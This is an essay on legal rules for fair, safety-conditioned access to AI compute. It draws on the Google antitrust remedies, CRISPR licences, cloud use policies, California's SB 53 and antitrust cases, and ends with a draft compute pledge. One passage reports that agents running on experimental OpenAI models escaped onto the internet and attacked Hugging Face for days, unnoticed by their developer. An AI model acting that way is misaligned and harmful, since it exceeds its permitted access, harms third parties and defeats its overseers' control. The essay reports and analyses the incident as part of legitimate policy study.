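Almost six months after the judgment, the two sides were still arguing about how certification would work. Google wanted its lawyers to see everything that other companies had given the committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May limited them mostly to information the committee had relied on, because Mehta feared that companies would otherwise tell the committee less. Google can see the information behind a certification, including a competitor's business plan, only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Some states had wanted Google to see the plans only if the judge ordered their release.

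Google later told the court that the plaintiffs' proposed measures were unreasonable and went beyond its order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Google appealed in January 2026 and in May asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse the ruling, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. The enforcers are also appealing, and they challenge Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quoted Google's answer that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search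 Appeal*. If Google wins outright, the court will overturn the verdict and Google will no longer have to share its data.

### How Brussels specified fair terms

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on FRAND terms, after anonymising any personal data. The EU did not have to prove that Google had broken the law for this duty to apply.

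In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that, to protect privacy, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land, which reviewed the Commission's reasoning, reports that this rule and a similar one removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, the rare searches that small search engines seldom see. The data was on average four and a half months old and cost €1.6 million to €9.9 million per quarter for all of Europe. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

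Google had a sound reason for caution, because a rare search can identify the person who typed it. But the precaution it chose, without anyone else's approval, made the data nearly useless to rivals. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do, and it adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

To anonymise search data, Google must delete names, account details and exact times, drop queries that are very long or contain rare terms, and make locations less precise. Each user must then belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For example, if twelve people a year searched for a Sunday plumber in a small Irish town, Google's old rule would have removed the query because too few people had typed it. The new rule could keep it if the words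 are common and the location is broad enough.

Recipients must also keep the data in a separate environment. They may not try to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

**Eligibility.** A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Chatbots with search functions count, which Google had resisted. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions, and companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. PPC Land lists four indicators of such a risk, including whether the country's laws make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone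 is known to have exploited them. Google did not write these criteria, and it has to ask the Commission if it wants to exclude a company on wider grounds of public security.

The size rules are cruder. A three-year-old company that launched its search engine in Europe last year would fail, however good its security.

Google can charge recipients for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the extra capital it needs that is no higher than its own cost of capital. If sharing costs €4 million a year and needs €10 million of equipment, and Google's cost of capital is 9%, it can charge up to €4.9 million a year, or €700,000 for each of seven equal recipients. At Google's old prices, a year of data for the whole of Europe cost €6.4 million to €39.6 million.

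The price formula would suit compute less well because, at cost plus a capped return, far more developers would want scarce chips than could get them. The provider would also need a rule for who gets them first.

Google says the privacy protections are too weak. In April its security team claimed to have linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the proposed rules. The Commission revised its method in June. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid for advice, disputes Google's tests, according to PPC Land. That summer Google asked for 60 more days of development and 30 days of independent testing. The request had some merit, since each side's experts have an interest in the answer. The Commission refused because the law gave it six months to decide. It will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if the facts change.

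The Commission had another reason to be wary of Google's warnings. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties after the public consultation opened, and later confirmed that it had paid several of those who responded. An independent reviewer of a compute provider's security decisions would need to ask who had funded the experts who wrote to the reviewer.

Google must start sharing data in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It challenged the data-sharing order in September (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and asked the EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request yet.

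### Android Auto and the missing template

Android Auto shows apps from a driver's phone on the car's screen. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the lack of a template for charging apps. Templates are standard layouts that limit what an app can show a driver, and Google already had them for media and messaging apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million in 2021, as SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) recounts.

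Italy's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply Article 102 to the refusal. The Court answered in February 2025. Its reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A dominant company that built a platform for other companies' apps may have to connect an app that could survive without it, so the Bronner test does not apply.
2. The company may refuse if connecting the app would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or would be impossible for other technical reasons.
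3. The lack of a template is not a sufficient reason. If none of those obstacles exists, the company must develop a template within a reasonable period.
4. It may charge an appropriate fee, which takes into account the other company's needs, the actual cost of the work and the platform owner's right to benefit from it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) summarizes the ruling. The fee rule is more generous to the owner than the one for search data, since the owner can earn more than its cost of capital. The Court did not say how many months are reasonable, because that depends on the work involved.

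The law firm Arnold & Porter called the ruling "not a straight win" for the Italian authority in *The CJEU’s Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025). The Court had interpreted the law, but the Italian judges still had to apply it. They later upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law. Reuters (2025) noted that Google had by then solved the problem with the app, which makes it hard to believe that security ever ruled out a connection.

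A dominant cloud company would find it difficult to refuse a developer merely because its standard service is not secure enough for frontier models. Unless it could show that a more secure service was impossible or unsafe, it would have to build one within a reasonable time, though it could charge for it. But the Court was considering an app that took no capacity from anyone else, so the ruling does not help a developer when the company has no chips left.

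### A test for security refusals

No court has combined these rules into one test, but together they suggest four questions to ask about a refusal on security grounds.

| Question | American search judgment | EU search-data decision | Android Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner or a regulator state the risk in advance? | Yes for data security, but "national security" is undefined | Yes, with published criteria | The Court did not require it |
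| Does the rule apply equally? | All competitors requalify each year, even Microsoft | All recipients face the same criteria and audits | Google's own map app already ran on the platform |
| Is the refusal proportionate? | Altered data and limits on its use reduce the risk first | The same, with a separate environment for the data | The owner must build a safe connection if it can |
| Can someone other than the owner review it? | The plaintiffs decide and Google can go to the judge | The Commission, auditors and EU courts | The competition authority and the courts, after years |

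The second question has the least support if it means that the owner must meet its own standard. Neither search order requires Google to pass the audits that its competitors face. This is reasonable because Google already holds the data, while each new recipient creates another place from which it could leak. That reasoning does not apply to a compute provider with its own AI laboratory, because the laboratory and the customer each hold a valuable model, and a thief could do as much harm with either.

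### A provider that fails its own standard

Suppose a cloud company publishes rules for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A rival laboratory asks to rent 20,000 chips, and the company refuses because the rival breaks one of the rules, even though the company's own laboratory breaks two.

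| Published rule | Rival | Provider's own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 50 people can copy the weights | 80 people | 300 people |
| An outside firm has tested security in the past year | Yes | No, the last test was 20 months ago |
| Weights are encrypted in storage | Yes | Yes |

The refusal passes the first question because the provider published the rules before the rival applied. It would fail if the provider had set the limit of 50 after learning that the rival had 80.

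It fails the second. The provider has accepted a greater risk from its own staff, which suggests it does not think 80 people are too many. The provider could reply that its laboratory has other protections, such as closer monitoring of those 300 people. That might be a good answer if an outsider had checked the claim, but the rival should then be allowed to use the same protections instead of meeting the limit.

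A better reply is that the rival's weakness exists whatever the provider does, and that admitting a second careless laboratory makes nobody safer. The provider should therefore keep the rule for both laboratories. It could give them 90 days to comply and stop supplying new chips to either one that misses the deadline. To stop the provider from weakening the rule for both, the pledge could tie the rule to an outside standard, such as the scale of five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024.

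The refusal is also hard to defend as proportionate. The rival could probably cut its list from 80 people to 50 in a few weeks, and the provider can reduce the risk in the meantime because it controls the building and the network. If the weights take up two terabytes and the provider lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the training cluster, a thief would need 200 days to send out a full copy. The provider could charge for setting up the limit, as Google may for a template. A total refusal would be easier to justify if intruders were already inside the rival's systems, because waiting even a few days could then be dangerous.

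Without an outside reviewer, the rival would never learn about the 300 people or the overdue test. The reviewer would need the technical committee's power to inspect the owner's systems, and the provider should pay for the review. The reviewer would also have to keep most of the rival's security records from the provider. Mehta's May order offers a workable rule, under which the provider would see only what the reviewer relied on, and would see sensitive plans only if it needed them to decide whether to object.

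## Safety conditions in gene-editing licences and AI compute contracts

The security rules in Google's cases determine who may receive search data or connect an app. A compute provider may also want to control what a customer does with its access, for instance by forbidding it to train a model that helps people build weapons. Patent owners have written such conditions into licences, including a 2016 gene-editing licence.

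### The Broad Institute's licence to Monsanto

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen point in a living cell. The Broad Institute, a research centre that works with MIT and Harvard, owns some of the basic patents on it. In September 2016 the institute licensed them to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture, but banned three applications. Rozen, the institute's chief business officer at the time, explained the reasons in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*.

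| Banned use | Reason | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gene drives, which spread a new gene through a whole species | They could disrupt ecosystems | None |
| Sterile seeds | Farmers would have to buy new seed every year | Plants that are naturally sterile |
| Changing tobacco plants | Smoking kills | Basic research, and growing other products, such as medical proteins, in tobacco |

The Broad Institute had earlier licensed CRISPR to Editas Medicine for treating human disease but barred it from altering human embryos, eggs or sperm (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017, *The rise of the ethical license*). The seed company Pioneer controlled other CRISPR patents. When it and the institute began licensing their patents together, they kept the three agricultural bans (Broad Institute, *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*).

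Monsanto accepted the bans in a contract, so the institute can sue if Monsanto breaks them. Guerrini and colleagues add that a licence can set penalties in advance, whereas most professional guidelines have no legal force. The institute can also sue for patent infringement. In General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric (1938), a company with a licence to make amplifiers for home use knowingly sold them for use in cinemas, and the Supreme Court held that this infringed the patents. A seed company that uses CRISPR for a banned purpose likewise infringes the patents, and a court can order it to stop. The institute could normally end the licence as well.

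The bans also name uses that an outsider can recognise. For example, a judge can determine whether a plant produces fertile seed without deciding whether Monsanto benefits humanity.

Breaches of licence conditions can be hard to detect. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) point out in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* that patent owners have to do their own policing. A competitor could buy a bag of seed and test it, but nobody outside the company would see an experiment in a greenhouse. Owners may also be reluctant to look for breaches. Guerrini and colleagues observe that ethical restrictions lower the price of a licence, and that policing them makes the owner responsible for difficult moral judgments.

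The Broad Institute alone wrote the bans in its gene-editing licences, and it can drop them without anyone else's agreement. Scheinerman and Sherkow warn that such private limits could be reversed quickly and that the public has no say in them. The bans also bind only those who need a licence to the institute's patents. The University of California claims the same basic invention, and Europe's patent office has ruled against the Broad Institute, so a European company may not need the institute's permission.

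No court seems to have had to enforce the three bans, but that is weak evidence that they work, because Monsanto gave up little by accepting them. It had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and no company had ever sold any. A safety condition on compute would more often forbid something the customer badly wants to do. The institute also had no seed business to protect, while Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would be setting conditions for companies whose models compete with their own.

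### What cloud companies forbid and what they can see

A cloud company can enforce a condition more easily than a patent owner because it keeps the servers and can switch them off. A chip maker has less control over chips it has sold. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner that sells a product gives up its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it attaches to the sale. Nvidia could make a buyer promise not to use its chips in certain ways, but it would have only a contract claim against that buyer and usually none against the next owner.

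Cloud companies already restrict how customers use their services. Amazon's general policy bans committing fraud, encouraging violence or terrorism, and breaking into other people's computers. A separate policy for its AI services bans deliberate disinformation and weapons that kill without human authorisation. Microsoft forbids customers from mining cryptocurrency without its approval, which shows that a provider can restrict types of computing as well as harmful uses.

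These rules apply to all kinds of customers, including small shops with a website, and contain little about how a developer should test a model or guard its weights. Frontier developers' contracts may contain more, but those contracts are private.

Even so, the general rules would cover some of the worst AI accidents. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together. If a provider's servers had run the agents, the provider could point to its ban on breaking into computers. OpenAI could reply that none of its staff had told the agents to attack anyone. A policy against *using* the service for hacking does not clearly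 cover a customer that lost control of its software.

The provider would probably not have noticed the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and a cloud company knows less than its customer does. The provider can see who pays, how many chips of which type they rent, how much power the chips draw, and how much data moves in and out. From this it can often tell training from everyday use, because thousands of chips in a training run exchange data in step for weeks. But it normally promises not to read the customer's data, and the customer can encrypt it, so the provider cannot tell what subject a model is learning.

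In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. That August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, checked its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, without opening the customer's files. In September it switched off some of the unit's services. The records were enough to support the accusation, but Microsoft had not found the problem itself before journalists reported it.

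### Identity checks and reports of large training runs

Several proposals would have providers collect more information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a wider scheme in 2023, in which providers would check customers as banks do, keep records of their largest users and pass suspicious cases to the government. Separately, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

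A provider could estimate the size of a training run from its rental records. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 50,000 of them could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 in 30 days. Real training runs use much less of each chip's capacity. At 40%, the total would be about 5 × 10^25, or half the old reporting threshold. The provider can calculate the maximum without looking at the customer's work, but only the customer knows the true figure.

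A developer can also divide its work between providers. If it trains a model on Google's servers and refines it on Amazon's, neither provider can calculate the total compute used. Any reporting duty would therefore have to fall partly on the developer, with the providers' records used to check its reports.

Such reports create a fairness problem because they reveal rivals' training schedules, which are valuable information. If Google learns that a customer has started its largest training run yet, Google DeepMind should not find out. The provider could send the figures directly to a regulator or an independent record keeper and bar its laboratory and sales staff from seeing them.

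### A duty that no pledge can waive

Governments set some conditions on access. Chinese developers that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

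A provider covered by that rule cannot promise to serve every developer that can pay, and a court would not enforce such a promise if keeping it meant breaking the law. The pledge should state this exception. Otherwise a refused customer cannot tell whether the provider was legally required to refuse or chose to.

A provider can use a legal duty as a pretext for refusing a customer, though less easily than a rule it wrote itself. "Significant" is a matter of degree, and a cautious provider might turn away a Singaporean start-up with one Chinese investor to avoid the paperwork. The pledge could require the provider to name the legal rule behind each refusal and to apply for a licence when the customer asks. The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim one and can still revise it after hearing comments, so a pledge should refer to the law in force on the day of the refusal.

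### The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four parts:

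1. Each company controls its models during training and use, watching for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and preventing the models from hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and reads the auditors' reports.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most obvious power to act if a company misleads the public about its controls.

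Three of the signatories, Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, also supply compute. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The four parts concern a company's own models, and none requires a provider to check its customers or treat them fairly.

Companies' record on earlier promises suggests how well they might keep fairness pledges. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems, and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

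The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept a promise and scored zero for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Nvidia, scored zero. Companies have security reasons not to publish details of their defences. Some of the eleven also develop few models, and Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular parts of the supply chain instead of giving every company the same list.

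But the study gives good reason to distrust the 2026 version too. Nobody had the job of checking the earlier promises, so the public could judge them only by what the companies chose to publish. The Joint Commitment improves on this by including outside auditors, but each company's auditor reports to that company's own board.

The 2023 text had another drafting fault that a compute pledge should avoid. The first version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so it did not cover a company's next model if it was slightly less powerful than the leader's. For companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

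### California's SB 53

California has turned a similar promise into a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Each company chooses most of the rules in its framework, but breaking them can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover.

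The maximum penalty is only $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it and far less for OpenAI or Google. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to place it in one of three tiers for each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on three later releases, among them GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident"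 that it complied and pointed to assessments under another of its safety frameworks. The Midas Project replied that this other framework does not cover loss of control.

At the maximum penalty, three violations would cost $3 million. But The Midas Project could easily make its accusation without a subpoena, because OpenAI had promised something definite and anyone could check its reports for the tiers. It would be as easy to tell whether a compute provider had broken a promise to publish its average delivery time each quarter.

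California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since served a subpoena on OpenAI, on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued the company in November over the Hugging Face attack. He accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law covers conduct that breaks other statutes.

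Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. If that theory succeeds, California could use the same unfair competition law against a compute provider that made false statements about fair access. Google and Nvidia are both based in the state. A business that has lost money can also sue under this law. It cannot collect damages, but it can ask a court to stop the unfair practice, which a developer about to lose its servers would need more than money.

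SB 53 may soon get stricter. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state recommended state-written safety standards, compulsory outside testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are proposals, and new Californian laws usually take effect the following January at the earliest. Moses (2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*) expects resistance from a federal Justice Department task force that targets state AI laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

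A provider could use SB 53 in its contracts by requiring each large developer to follow its own published framework. The provider could not slant this condition against a rival, because the rival would have written the rules. But a developer might write undemanding rules, and the provider would have to wait for someone else to establish a breach. The state, for example, had only just filed its complaint four months after the Hugging Face attack.

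### Safety as a pretext

The main objection to safety conditions is that a provider can use them to shut out a competitor. AI suppliers already restrict rivals through their terms of use. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, except for safety testing, for breaking terms that forbid customers to use the models to build competing products. Anthropic did not claim that it did this for safety, but a provider bound by a fairness pledge would have to, since safety might be the only ground for refusal the pledge allowed. Musk's claim that SpaceX could take compute back from a customer whose AI harms humanity is broad enough to cover almost any dispute.

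A customer can be left without hosting while its lawsuit is pending, as Parler's case against Amazon shows. Amazon suspended its hosting of Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had broken their contract and was helping Twitter, a larger customer that carried similar posts. Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler had not denied breaking the use policy, and she read the contract as letting Amazon suspend it at once. She found very little evidence that Amazon had conspired with Twitter. Amazon did not host Twitter's feed at the time, so it could not have taken that feed down.

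Amazon seems to have had good grounds for suspending Parler, but a provider with weak grounds could have done the same under the same contract. Parler was offline for about five weeks, and a frontier developer would find it much harder than a social network to move to new servers in that time.

Defenders of safety conditions argue that a provider that had to serve everyone could not stop a customer whose agents were attacking hospitals, and that few companies would sign such a pledge. They can also draw on the Broad Institute's licence to argue that a provider has less room to invent a reason for refusing service if the contract lists forbidden uses and the evidence that counts, such as a report from the victim of an attack. The test for security refusals drawn from Google's cases would add an outside reviewer and apply the same rule to the provider's own laboratory.

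The provider can also act against the harm without ending the contract. Microsoft switched off particular services for the Israeli unit but kept the defence ministry as a customer. Similarly, a provider could isolate the machines carrying out an attack and leave the developer's other servers running. If 200 of a developer's 100,000 chips were used in an attack, a provider that cut off all 100,000 would have to justify including the 99,800 that were not involved.

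These replies work better for attacks than for training. An attack has a victim and leaves traces on other people's computers. A claim that a rival is training a dangerously capable model is a prediction about something the provider cannot see, and the provider's own laboratory may be training a similar model. A provider that wants to act on that prediction should take it to a government, which can inspect both laboratories.

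Nvidia should not judge a safety condition in OpenAI's contracts. It supplies the chips on which much of OpenAI's work runs, and US justice officials are examining its acquisition of Hugging Face. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia would have a real grievance against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and an interest in the outcome.

### Why joint safety terms carry more legal risk

If one provider bans a dangerous use, the customer can try another. The Broad Institute could set conditions alone because its patents were hard to avoid in the United States, and no cloud company has that kind of control. Providers would therefore have more effect if they adopted the same conditions together, but antitrust law treats joint action much more harshly than a single company's decisions. A single company without monopoly power may generally choose its customers and its terms. Section 1 of the Sherman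 Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plaintiff does not need to show that any of them is a monopolist.

Good intentions are not a defence to an antitrust claim. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. A company may try to show that an agreement helps competition, but it can't argue that competition itself is bad for the public. Compute providers that agreed to ration chips on the grounds that competition in AI is dangerous would be making the same argument as the engineers.

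An earlier case is an even closer parallel to compute. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas equipment, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners' product failed twice. The company alleged that its burner was safer than approved ones, that the tests were not objective, that competitors influenced the decisions, and that the utilities would not supply gas to customers who used unapproved burners. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon ran a joint safety test and refused servers to developers that failed it, a developer could bring nearly the same complaint.

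Companies have also corrupted genuine safety standards. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring paid for about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe, which they argued gave off toxic fumes in a fire. They won the vote, but in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that they could be liable under antitrust law. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit the public, but only where the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

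On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The plaintiffs have a difficult case if public statements are all they have, because under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) a complaint must contain facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour.

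Eleven days later, leaders of all four companies signed the Joint Commitment. It contains no promise to slow down, so it does not prove the subscribers' claim. But Deutscher reported that the signatories' representatives will meet regularly to set safety standards. The signed document and the meetings would make any later agreement on limits easier to prove. The President's signature would not protect the companies. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that approval without authority from Congress gave them no immunity.

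Providers can reduce the antitrust risk by separately adopting the same outside standard, such as RAND's security levels for model weights. They should not discuss which customers fail it, and each should decide independently to refuse. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance and review letters bind only the government, so customers like the chatbot subscribers could still sue for three times their losses.

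## A model compute pledge, tested on three disputes

Musk's promise to AI companies was two sentences long. A pledge a developer could enforce has to be longer, but it can fit on two pages. The draft below would suit a company that rents out AI chips and also trains its own models. It takes the form of an English deed, and "we" means the provider.

### The draft

> 1. Any company that develops AI models, can pay our published price, and has asked us for at least 1,000 chips may register for £1 and enforce this deed by arbitration in London. No supply contract overrides the deed, and we will not ask customers to give up their rights under it.

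English judges award damages when someone breaks a promise made by deed without payment, but they will not order that person to keep it. A developer about to lose its servers needs such an order, and a token payment for the promise is enough to make one available. In Mountford v. Scott (1975), the Court of Appeal enforced an option to buy a house when the buyer had paid £1 for the option.

> 2. The deed covers every AI chip we own or lease, in any country, including chips our own laboratory uses and chips we rent out through resellers.

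Otherwise a provider could keep its promise on old chips and put the new ones in a subsidiary.

> 3. We will publish a price for each type of chip, order size and contract length, and offer those prices to everyone. Every January we will publish the share of our chips we reserve for our laboratory. To get more than that share, the laboratory will join the same queue as everyone else. We will not give any company priority on the grounds that we own part of it.

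The clause regulates the laboratory's place in the queue. Charging it the same price as outside customers would not restrain it, because its rent stays inside the company. Customers can see the laboratory's share of the compute before they sign.

> 4. If we cannot supply all the chips we have promised, we will fill any orders that the law puts first, then cut every customer's chips and our own laboratory's by the same percentage of what each held 90 days earlier. We will send everyone the figures within two days. New chips go to customers in the order they apply and pay a deposit.

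The 90-day rule keeps the laboratory from taking extra chips when it sees a shortage coming. The deposit discourages companies from queuing for chips they may not want.

> 5. If we and a customer cannot agree on a price within 30 days, the customer may ask for final-offer arbitration. Within 60 days, the arbitrator will choose the offer closer to what a new customer with other choices would pay. The customer's outside lawyers may read our comparable contracts before the customer makes its offer. Both sides must accept the result for a year.

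Reading the contracts removes much of the provider's advantage in guessing the arbitrator's figure. The one-year commitment stops a customer from asking for a price and then refusing it, as Apple wanted to do in its case against Motorola.

> 6. We will give 180 days' written notice, including our new terms, before we end a contract or change its price. The customer may then renew once, for a year, at the agreed or arbitrated price. During any dispute, we will keep the customer's servers running if it pays the old rent on time and puts the difference between the old rent and what independent cloud companies charge into a blocked account.

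A large developer needs many months to move. A single renewal gives it that time without making the provider host a competitor for ever.

> 7. We will restrict a customer's service on safety grounds only for uses on our published list, which also binds our laboratory. We will send the customer our evidence and allow 14 days to correct the problem. If harm is under way, we may disconnect the machines involved at once. We must then justify the disconnection to an outside reviewer within 24 hours, and the reviewer will rule within 72 hours.

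The provider has to be able to stop an attack, but it should not decide alone how long a competitor stays offline.

> 8. We will pay an auditor, chosen by the arbitration body, to inspect our records every quarter. The auditor will publish waiting and repair times for outside customers and for our laboratory, and our chief executive will sign the figures.

Customers can see only their own servers. A false figure over a signature would also give the Federal Trade Commission a simple case.

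> 9. We will not sell or lease out a data centre covered by this deed unless the new operator signs the deed too. If someone buys one of our customers, the buyer takes over that customer's rights to the chips it already rents.

The first sentence deals with the problem in N-Data, where a later owner ignored an earlier owner's promise. The second keeps a large company from buying a start-up to get the start-up's place in the queue.

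> 10. We may strengthen this deed at any time. We may weaken or end it only on two years' notice, and contracts signed before the notice keep the old terms until they expire.

Like the Mellanox conditions, the deed has no fixed expiry date, so a provider can't wait for it to lapse. But few companies would sign a pledge they could never end.

### Earlier proposals

The price clause adapts an idea from patent law. Lemley and Shapiro (2013), in *A Simple Approach to Setting Reasonable Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents*, suggested that standards bodies should make patent owners accept final-offer arbitration with any user that wants a licence. A user that refused arbitration would lose its right to FRAND terms. The arbitrator would set only the royalty, and the parties would settle the other terms themselves. Setting a fair rent does not increase the supply of chips, so a compute pledge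 also needs a queue.

Lemley and Shapiro would let the patent owner insist that the user make the same promise about its own essential patents. A compute provider could likewise ask developers, including AI laboratories, to treat their own customers fairly. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had cut back the access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, to its best models after press reports that OpenAI would buy it. Anthropic also sold a coding tool that competed with Windsurf's. Such a condition might persuade Google to sign, since Anthropic would have to give something up too. But the provider could then answer any complaint about compute by accusing the customer of treating somebody else unfairly, so the draft pledge leaves the condition out.

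In *Mandating Final-Offer Arbitration of FRAND Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents*, the economist J. Gregory Sidak opposed compulsory arbitration and argued that Lemley and Shapiro's proposal lacked sufficient facts or data. He accepted that companies might choose arbitration voluntarily, as a provider does when it signs a deed. His complaint about evidence still has force, because the Comcast conditions produced only one published decision in an online-video case.

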